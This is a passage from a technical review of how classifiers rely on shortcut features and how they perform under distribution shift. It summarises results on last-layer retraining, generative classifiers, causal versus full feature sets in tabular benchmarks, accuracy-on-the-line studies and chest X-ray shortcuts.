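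Deep feature reweighting first trains a network on all the data with ERM. It then discards the last layer, freezes the rest, and fits a logistic regression to the network's internal features on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. In Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of land and water birds on each background. The network supplies 2,048 features, often more than there are balanced examples, so the regression penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. The method repeats the fit on ten balanced samples and averages the weights.

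For Waterbirds, the smallest group available for this step had only 133 images. The other dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities labelled as blond or not. Gender is the shortcut, and blond men make up about 1% of the training images.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
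| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. In a stricter test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from the data used in the first step, so the model learned its internal features from data with no blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 21.7% before they retrained the last layer and 89.0% after.

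This is strong evidence that networks often learn features they hardly use, but they don't always learn them. Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, a new last layer could not identify them with high accuracy. A few conflicting examples seem to be enough to make a network learn the harder half of the image, as expected under the compression account.

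Retraining the last layer also did little to change a network that recognized objects by texture. On images where shape and texture indicated different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them gave 81%.

The method also requires someone to identify the shortcut and find examples where it fails. A lender, for example, would need defaulters and payers with each type of phone, in equal numbers. The networks in the main tests were also pretrained on ImageNet, which made a large difference on the small Waterbirds dataset but not on CelebA.

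### Classifiers that model the whole input

Another approach changes the task so that a shortcut cannot satisfy it. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier estimates P(Y | X). A generative classifier estimates how likely the whole input would be under each label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

predicted label = the y with the highest p(x | y) × P(y).

A discriminative network can reach almost zero loss on most images of cows by recognizing grass, and it then learns little about cows from those images. A generative model must also account for the cow's shape, its fur and everything else in the picture.

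Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern image and text generators. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The classifier adds noise to a test image, estimates that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. For text, a language model reads the comment once after each label's marker, and the classifier chooses the label that makes the comment's words most probable.

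These classifiers were tested on five benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and its test images come from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images, and performance is measured on the region where the classifier does worst in a later period. CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, grouped by the people they mention. The comparison column shows the best of three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

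| Benchmark | In-distribution: ERM / generative | Shifted or worst-group: ERM | Best of three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

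The generative classifier did best under every shift, although its lead on CelebA was tiny and it lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy on CivilComments. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy, not worst-group accuracy, which helps explain why ERM scored so much lower on Waterbirds than in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. One of the three other methods was a version of last-layer retraining, but it balanced only the labels and not the backgrounds, so its poor score on Waterbirds does not contradict the earlier success.

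Two checks support the explanation that the generative task makes the network keep learning about all features. First, on CivilComments, the training signal from majority examples soon vanished in the discriminative network but not in the generative one. Second, learning to predict the text was not enough by itself. With the same architecture, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for a network that predicted only the label, 35.4% for one that also predicted the text without being given the label, and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

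The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation classification requires, which Li and colleagues call impractically high at present. The diffusion models needed 100 noise samples for each possible label of every test image.

A classifier that models every feature can still rely on the wrong ones. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, on synthetic data with a stable feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and many noise features. The generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they increased the stable feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse both in and out of distribution. It gives more weight to features that vary little among cases with the same label, and a feature that causes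 the label may vary a lot. Many people with low incomes repay their loans, for example, so a generative credit model could still rely more on a proxy than on income.

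## Tests on tables of data: all features, causal features and missing columns

Models that use few features are easier to compare with models that use many when the data are tables rather than images, because every column has a name. A researcher can delete the columns that are not causes of the label, train the same kind of model again and test both versions in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues.

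### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's columns by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a column causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. Their wider set of "arguably causal" columns also includes those that plausibly influence the outcome and those that may both influence it and respond to it. A column is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly influences it and it is hard to argue that the column influences the outcome. One task is to predict whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with racial groups as the environments.

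| Set of columns for diabetes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (includes the 4 above) | 17 | body mass index, diet, exercise, alcohol, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke, health insurance |
| All | 25 | the 17 and the 6, plus state and survey year |

Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes and insulin treatment can cause weight gain.

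On each set, they trained tree ensembles, ordinary neural networks, networks designed for tables and several methods meant to improve robustness. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on in-distribution validation data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

### All columns won, sometimes by very little

In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every column had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal columns did at least as well as those trained on the strictly causal ones in every task.

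The advantage of using all features varied widely between tasks. For diabetes, the out-of-distribution accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot run from about 82.5% to 83.5%, and that range includes a model that gives everyone the same answer. The accuracies run from about 95% to 96% for unemployment and from roughly 60% to 80% for predicting high income. The four causal columns in the income task are age, sex, race and place of birth, so it is no surprise that a model with occupation and working hours does much better.

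In seven tasks, models trained on the strictly causal columns did little more than predict the most common outcome. Such a model's shift gap is the change in how common that outcome is, so it isn't evidence about whether causes are stable. The causal columns had a clearly smaller shift gap in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and the models achieved it by predicting the most common outcome. The full table had a significantly smaller gap in seven other tasks.

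The arguably causal columns are a fairer comparison. Classifiers trained on them had shift gaps indistinguishable from those of classifiers trained on the full table in 15 of the 16 tasks. But this set often contains nearly all the columns (39 of 40 for predicting sepsis), so similar results are unsurprising.

The sorting might also contain mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal columns one at a time, added single columns to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of columns in each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full table in only one task, predicting whether a pupil at a new school will answer a question in an online learning tool correctly on the first attempt. Every winning subset left out the column for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That column is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the result doesn't support selecting causal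 columns. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, and the model may have learned little about skills that were rare in training.

Some of the most useful columns were proxies. Removing marital status or insurance through an employer significantly lowered out-of-distribution accuracy in predicting income, and removing the hospital did the same for sepsis. Nastl and Hardt suggest that employer insurance reflects a person's economic and social environment, and that hospitals serve populations with different risks.

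Five tasks had anti-causal columns. Models trained on only these columns were no better in distribution than a constant guess, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. But adding these columns to the causal or arguably causal ones raised out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not help the causal approach. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers could run it. Two classic search algorithms returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although it is probably an effect. In a preliminary test on 1,000 cases, a third algorithm returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

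### Why the minimax theorem still holds

The minimax theorem behind causal selection concerns only the worst case, so a model that uses more columns may still do far better in the environment where someone uses it. The tests therefore cast doubt on how often the theorem's conditions hold and how often its worst case occurs, not on its proof.

The effect of a shift depends heavily on which quantity shifts, as the earlier example of a toxin, an illness and a blood test shows. The mean squared error was 10 using the toxin alone and 0.9 using both the toxin and the blood test. Suppose one quantity is 3.3 higher in the new environment, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the test's noise.

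| What is 3.3 higher in the new environment | Error with cause only | Error with both features |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin exposure | 10 | 0.9 |
| The blood test, for a reason unrelated to the illness | 10 | 10 |
| The severity of the illness, for an unrecorded reason | 21 | 1.0 |

The causal model performs equally well only in the second row, and performs better only if the test shifts further. In the third row it captures none of the increase in severity, while the blood test reflects most of it.

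Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations. They generated data from a known causal structure, with either linear relationships or randomly initialized neural networks, and trained classifiers on 1,000 cases. They then shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by amounts from 0 to 10, where the noise in each variable had a standard deviation of 1. Using all features gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features, in which case using only causal features was more accurate.

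Real causes can also be less stable than the theorem requires. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Conversely, they point out that one classifier can be best in every environment if the environments are reweightings of one another, as in covariate shift.

Another possible explanation is that most columns in ordinary tables are causal, so ordinary training has few non-causal columns to rely on. *When Shift Happens* tested this with simulated tables of 50 columns, varying the share of causal columns from none to all. Ordinary methods still achieved a larger fraction of the best out-of-distribution accuracy than methods designed for robustness, so a high share of causal columns does not seem to be the whole explanation.

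### What an unnecessary column costs

Extra columns can harm a model's predictions even without a shift, because the model has to estimate what each one contributes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measures this harm. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others redundant. It consists of the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. A model restricted to causes therefore discards useful information whenever the data include an effect, which helps explain why anti-causal columns improved Nastl and Hardt's models.

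For ordinary linear regression with n training cases and p columns that include the whole boundary,

expected error = σ² + σ² × p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With 1,000 cases, 20 columns add 2% to the unavoidable error and 200 columns add 25%. With 100,000 cases, 200 columns add only 0.2%. Leaving out a necessary column is different, because its cost does not shrink as the data grow. Nastl and Hardt's income task has nearly a million training cases and 23 columns, so unnecessary columns cost its models almost nothing.

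Wan and colleagues tested the idea on 3,450 synthetic regression tables with 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 columns. Giving a model only the columns in the true boundary reduced its typical prediction error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, which shrinks all weights towards zero, and 24% for a neural network. XGBoost, a tree ensemble, and LASSO, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, already do much of the selection themselves, and their median error reductions were only 4% and 2%.

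In practice, someone has to find the boundary, and the search algorithms ran out of computing time before they reached the widest tables, where a small set helps most. On narrower tables, their selections rarely beat using all columns. The results favour a small set when cases are scarce, many columns are irrelevant and the designer already knows which columns matter. They involve no distribution shift, so they support small sets for efficiency rather than robustness.

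### Robust training on the same tasks

TableShift also tests whether a different training method helps when the columns stay the same. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, trying 100 combinations of settings for each. None consistently beat the tree ensembles XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Methods designed for robustness, including IRM, tended to have smaller shift gaps, but this was because they lost accuracy in distribution without gaining any out of distribution.

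Accuracy fell most in the tasks where the outcome's frequency changed most. In the four tasks with the largest changes, the tree ensembles lost more than 11 percentage points, including 34.5 points for pupils at new schools and 14.5 for predicting public health insurance among people with a different disability status. In the other eleven tasks, they lost between 1.3 and 6.3 points. Across tasks and methods, in-distribution accuracy and the change in outcome frequency together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

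Methods designed for changes in how often each outcome occurs did not eliminate the gaps, and often reduced accuracy in both settings. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the shift gap and their measure of concept shift, the kind of change that makes a proxy unreliable. Models with all features may therefore succeed partly because the shifts in the benchmark leave the proxies predictive.

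Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four other causally motivated methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on ordinary methods that used the arguably causal columns. In several tasks, their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models restricted to one of the two causal sets. This could mean that the methods found roughly the same features as the researchers, or just that they had little predictive power.

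### Causal guidance without deleting columns

A more favourable result for causal methods comes from automated feature engineering, in which a program builds new columns from existing ones, such as the monthly instalment divided by income. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first estimates a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents then choose, in turn, a group of columns, an operation such as division, and a second group if the operation needs one. The agents earn a reward when a new feature improves the validation score, and a larger one when the features draw on likely causes.

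Under both artificial and natural shifts, CAFE lost up to four times less performance than a similar system without causal guidance. Both systems construct features, and CAFE prefers causes but can still use proxies and other columns from the "other" group. The result therefore does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested what happens when the proxies are removed.

The result suggests that causal knowledge may help more in deciding which features to build from a table than in deciding which columns to delete. The fourfold figure is the most favourable case, and it measures how much performance fell, not how good it was after the shift. In their main analysis, Malarkkan and colleagues assume that no hidden cause affects several columns at once, that relationships are linear and that the shift leaves causal mechanisms unchanged. The 16 tasks probably violate conditions much like these.

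### When columns disappear

In all of these tests, the new environment supplies every column that the model expects. Cheng and colleagues removed columns after training, using 12 datasets and four kinds of feature shift:

- Single shift removes one column at a time, so that the loss can be compared with that column's importance.
- Most-relevant shift removes columns in order, starting with the ones most strongly correlated with the outcome.
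- Least-relevant shift starts with the most weakly correlated ones.
- Random shift removes random sets of a given size and averages the results over as many as 10,000 sets.

The loss of performance grew roughly linearly with the importance of the missing columns. A model that depends on a few strong proxies would therefore perform much worse if those columns were missing. But Cheng and colleagues measure importance by a column's correlation with the outcome, not by how much a particular model uses it, so a lender cannot use their ranking to identify the columns its own model could do without.

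The next table gives the average change in accuracy on binary classification tasks, relative to each model's accuracy with all columns.

| Model | 20% of columns missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | −7.6% | −21.8% | −32.8% |
| LightGBM (tree ensemble) | −6.5% | −19.2% | −31.0% |
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | −3.5% | −10.5% | −23.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | −2.4% | −6.2% | −18.5% |
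| NODE (neural network built from soft decision trees) | −0.9% | −3.1% | −10.9% |
| Llama3-8B (general language model) | −4.5% | −11.8% | −24.4% |
| TabLLM (language model adapted to tables) | −2.2% | −4.2% | −6.6% |
| UniPredict (language model adapted to tables) | −1.9% | −3.8% | −7.4% |

Tree ensembles, the strongest baseline in TableShift, were among the weakest models here, probably because trees split cases at sharp thresholds. When the benchmark fills a missing column with one typical value, every applicant goes down the same branch at each split on that column. Neural networks often respond more gradually, but one of them, ModernNCA, still lost 32.9% with four fifths of the columns missing, as much as XGBoost.

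Among the language models, only the two adapted to tables held steady. The general model, Llama3-8B, lost about as much performance as CatBoost. With 20% or 40% of columns missing, NODE lost less than either adapted language model. The adapted models lost less than NODE only when most columns were missing.

A model that makes little use of its columns loses little performance when they are missing. Cheng and colleagues report that models with better ordinary performance also tended to perform better with columns missing. Their test measures the drop in performance before anyone responds to the loss. A lender that knows it no longer has the phone type column can train a new tree ensemble without it, and then loses only the information that the remaining columns cannot replace.

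### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender gives the model records of past applicants and their outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new applicants without further training. Such a model might rely less on the shortcuts in any one table because its training covered many different relationships between columns.

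*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home equity loans, voting, and lead in children's blood. It did not find them inherently robust, as their AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 out of distribution. The largest falls were on the lead task, where the environments are poverty levels, and the smallest were on voting in a new region. As in TableShift, models that did better in distribution also tended to do better out of distribution.

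The loan task shows how much the choice of measure matters. Tree ensembles lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on it in TableShift, while the foundation models' AUC fell only moderately. The models and measures both differ, so this doesn't prove that foundation models are safer. Repayment rates differ greatly between the environments in this task, and as with label shift, that can make an approval threshold unsuitable while hardly affecting AUC.

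Loza and colleagues did not test tree ensembles, so their study cannot show which family is more robust. Their in-distribution test set for the loan task had only 278 cases, too few to separate models with similar scores. They conclude that the type of pre-training data makes little difference to robustness, but their grouping is doubtful because they put Google's TabFM with the models trained on real tables and elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic.

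Foundation models do not fully ignore irrelevant columns either. In the synthetic tables of Wan and colleagues, restricting the models to the true Markov boundary reduced error by a median of 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN. An estimated boundary was much less useful. With 200 columns, using only those selected by the most reliable search algorithm improved ridge regression on 98.9% of the tables but TabPFN on only 37.4%. Giving such a model a rough guess at the right columns could easily be worse than giving it the whole table.

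In October, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) reported a larger comparison of tree ensembles, neural networks and foundation models. It used eight datasets with natural shifts, mostly changes over time, on subjects including bank fraud, flight delays and weather. The training sets ranged from 10,000 cases to around ten million for the largest tables. More data usually improved performance under shift in all three families. Recent foundation models, such as TabPFN v3.5, benefited more consistently than older ones, in some cases up to about a million cases.

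On some datasets, adding more data from the old environment eventually made foundation models worse in the new one. When Rubachev and colleagues added cases closer to the new conditions to the model's examples, predictions improved, but they still got worse as the number of older cases grew. A lender with millions of old loans and a few thousand recent ones may therefore do better to leave out some of the old ones.

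## Whether robustness benchmarks break the proxies they test

In the tests on tabular data, models with access to every column usually did best after a shift. Either proxies are more dependable than their critics fear, or the tests did not include shifts that make them unreliable. Image classification researchers disagree on the same question, and the evidence there covers thousands of models.

### Accuracy on the line

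Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from a different environment (out-of-distribution accuracy) against its accuracy on new data from its training environment (in-distribution accuracy). For most of the shifts, the points fell close to a straight, upward-sloping line, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

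Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with a position on the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Data from the other environment | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
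| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models still lost accuracy under these shifts, so the line lay below the one where both accuracies are equal. Changing a model's size, regularization, training time or amount of training data only moved the model along the line.

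There were exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of only 0.44, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

Miller and colleagues concluded that, where the line holds, improving ordinary accuracy reliably improves accuracy under shift. A designer who expected only such shifts could choose the model with the best in-distribution score. But they said researchers should not work on ordinary accuracy alone. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), others often go further and take the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*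 (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already given that view some support. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets with several environments each, and carefully implemented ERM matched the best robust methods on all seven.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each class forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

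probit of out-of-distribution accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of in-distribution accuracy,

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The assumption that matters most to this dispute is that the shift is in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular classifier's weights, so the shift hurts all models about equally. Breaking a proxy shifts the data in exactly the direction that some classifiers rely on. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can be far from linear when an adversary who knows the models picks the direction.

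### When a shift exposes a proxy

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears because the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well in the new environment. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states in words that the spurious feature's link to the label must reverse, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough, for a shift to do this.

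A small invented model shows why both changes have this effect. Let Y be +1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default. Income S equals mY plus noise with variance 1, and a phone score Z equals μY plus noise with variance σ². The noise terms are independent and normally distributed. A classifier predicts the sign of S + wZ, where w is the weight on the proxy, so

accuracy = Φ( (m + wμ) / √(1 + w²σ²) ),

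where Φ turns a probit back into a percentage. In a new environment, μ becomes μ′ and σ becomes σ′, while income keeps its relationship to repayment. Using the proxy then lowers accuracy exactly when

m + wμ′ < m × √(1 + w²σ′²).

If μ′ is negative, the link has reversed, and any positive weight on the proxy does harm. If μ′ is positive, the proxy does harm only when its signal is weak compared with its noise. When m, μ and σ all equal 1, the best weight in training is 1, and the accuracies are as follows.

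| Weight on the proxy | In-distribution | Link slightly weaker (μ′ = 0.8) | Link much weaker (μ′ = 0.2) | Link reversed (μ′ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |

When the link weakens slightly, the models that rely more on the proxy still do best in both environments, and the line slopes upwards. In the last two columns it slopes downwards. Extra noise has the same effect, but at a weight of 1 the noise variance must more than triple before the proxy does harm. A proxy can therefore become noticeably worse without a benchmark showing that relying on it was a mistake.

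In this example the line can also stay positive under a harmful shift, if the models differ in how well they measure income. Suppose a second model has m = 2 and also gives the proxy a weight of 1. It scores 98.3% in training conditions and 94.0% in the new environment, where the link is much weaker, so it beats the first model in both. But it would have scored 97.7% in the new environment without the proxy. A positive line is good evidence that models with higher accuracy in training conditions tend to have higher accuracy after the shift, but weaker evidence that their proxies are harmless.

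Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments. Most showed accuracy on the line, so by their standard only a few were suitable for testing reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, reports that the team also found harmful correlations in the text of CivilComments. For future benchmarks, the team recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. COVID-19 disrupted two of the proxies in the census data from 2021.

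Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with misleading colours, is designed to break the proxy it tests. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which baseline methods had high accuracy in two environments but poor accuracy in a third, where the link between colour and label reverses. Adding another training environment with a positive link did not solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy. Averaging accuracy over the environments would have hidden most of these differences.

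Colored MNIST is artificial, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) also found the downward slope in several real datasets, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. *OoD Bench* (2022) gives one reason researchers may have overlooked it: much earlier work used datasets dominated by diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, rather than correlation shift, in which a feature's link to the label changes.

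The audit shows that most of these benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model depends on fragile proxies, but not that proxies break often. WILDS takes its shifts from real applications, and if most shifts a lender will meet are like those, using every correlation is a good policy even though nobody has tested its weak point. The same applies to Nastl and Hardt's results on tabular data.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

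A benchmark might also contain broken proxies that the average conceals. To look for them, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test cases each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the out-of-distribution cases on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It gives each case j a number s_j between 0 and 1 and minimizes

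corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected cases) + λ × (N − sum of s_j)²,

where corr is the correlation across models, on the probit scale, and N is the desired size of the subset. The second term keeps the subset close to that size. They repeated the search for many sizes and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The table gives the results for five test sets. The X-ray models detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested them on images from an institution outside the training data. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from a new camera location. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

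| Test set | Size of subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
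| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

The largest such subsets contained 30% of the cases in VLCS and 6% in PACS, two DomainBed datasets of everyday objects. Only the X-ray subset contained more than half of its test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that rank correlations support their conclusions, but the rank correlation at hospital 5 is positive, so a few unusual models may account for the negative figure there.

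A program that searches tens of thousands of cases for a negative correlation could find one by picking cases that the better models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the cases, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Chance mistakes by particular models would not carry over to new ones. The correlation also stayed negative, though weaker, when the selection and the test used different types of network, such as ResNets and vision transformers.

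Other controls tested different ways of choosing cases. Random subsets kept the full set's positive correlation, except for some very small ones. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases usually had a correlation near zero, partly because almost every model got them wrong. Choosing the images least similar to the training data did not reproduce the strong negative correlations either. So these negative correlations aren't a general property of small, difficult or unfamiliar subsets.

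These controls test new models but not new cases. The method has not been shown to describe a group of patients on whom better models will also do worse at another hospital. There is some evidence that the X-ray subset has a clinical meaning, since 68% of its images had a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full test set. That difference is modest for a subset that contains most of the images.

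Wrong labels are another possible explanation. If a healthy patient's image is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong, whichever models the researchers hold out. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the labels of ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection, came from written reports and not from a check of each image. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested models that were trained on images and captions but not on these tasks. Among those models, accuracy on the two sets of X-rays correlated at 0.94. Wrong labels should have penalized the better models in this group too, so the result favours the explanation that the other models learned shortcuts in training. It is not conclusive, because the test images may have been in some of these models' training data.

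A negative correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose a subset contains 77% of the test cases. A weak model scores 75% on that subset and 53% on the rest, while a strong model scores 74% and 96%. Their overall scores are about 70% and 79%. Accuracy on the subset is negatively correlated with overall accuracy, but the strong model loses only one point there and gains 43 on the rest. For a lender, the size of the loss and who bears it matter more than the sign of the correlation.

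### Wrong labels in the training data

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. If a borrower who repaid is labelled "default", the model cannot fit that label using features that predict repayment. It must use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the outcome but happen to distinguish that borrower from others.

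These weights do little damage in the training environment, where their effects on new cases tend to cancel, but they can do much more if the nuisance features shift together. Suppose each of k nuisance features has a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each one toward the wrong class by an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Together, the features lower the margin by an average of 0.05k, while the standard deviation of their combined effect grows only with √k. For a correctly classified case with a margin of 1, the probability that the prediction reverses is 6% with ten such features and 94% with forty.

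Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. For correctly classified cases in one class, the probability of an error after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here the k nuisance weights have sizes between τ and M, γ measures how far the average shift pushes against them, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest margin. The result requires C to be at most kτγ, so that the average shift can overcome every margin. In the example with forty features, the result guarantees an error probability of at least 71%.

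More training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy when some labels are wrong. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy with or without label errors. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose when all the labels were correct but fell when 20% were wrong, because larger training sets contained more errors for the model to memorize.

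On Colored MNIST, the line sloped upwards when few labels were wrong and downwards when many were. The link between colour and label was weaker in the new environment but not reversed, and as in the invented example above, such a change need not turn the line downwards by itself. Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. With 50% label noise, the line sloped downwards among networks that fitted every training label. It sloped upwards when the labels were clean and, less clearly, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels. A lender with unreliable default records therefore has a reason to stop training before the model fits every record.

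### Proxies that broke in chest X-rays

The best-known real failures come from medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network for a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain.

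| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain (80% of them) | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

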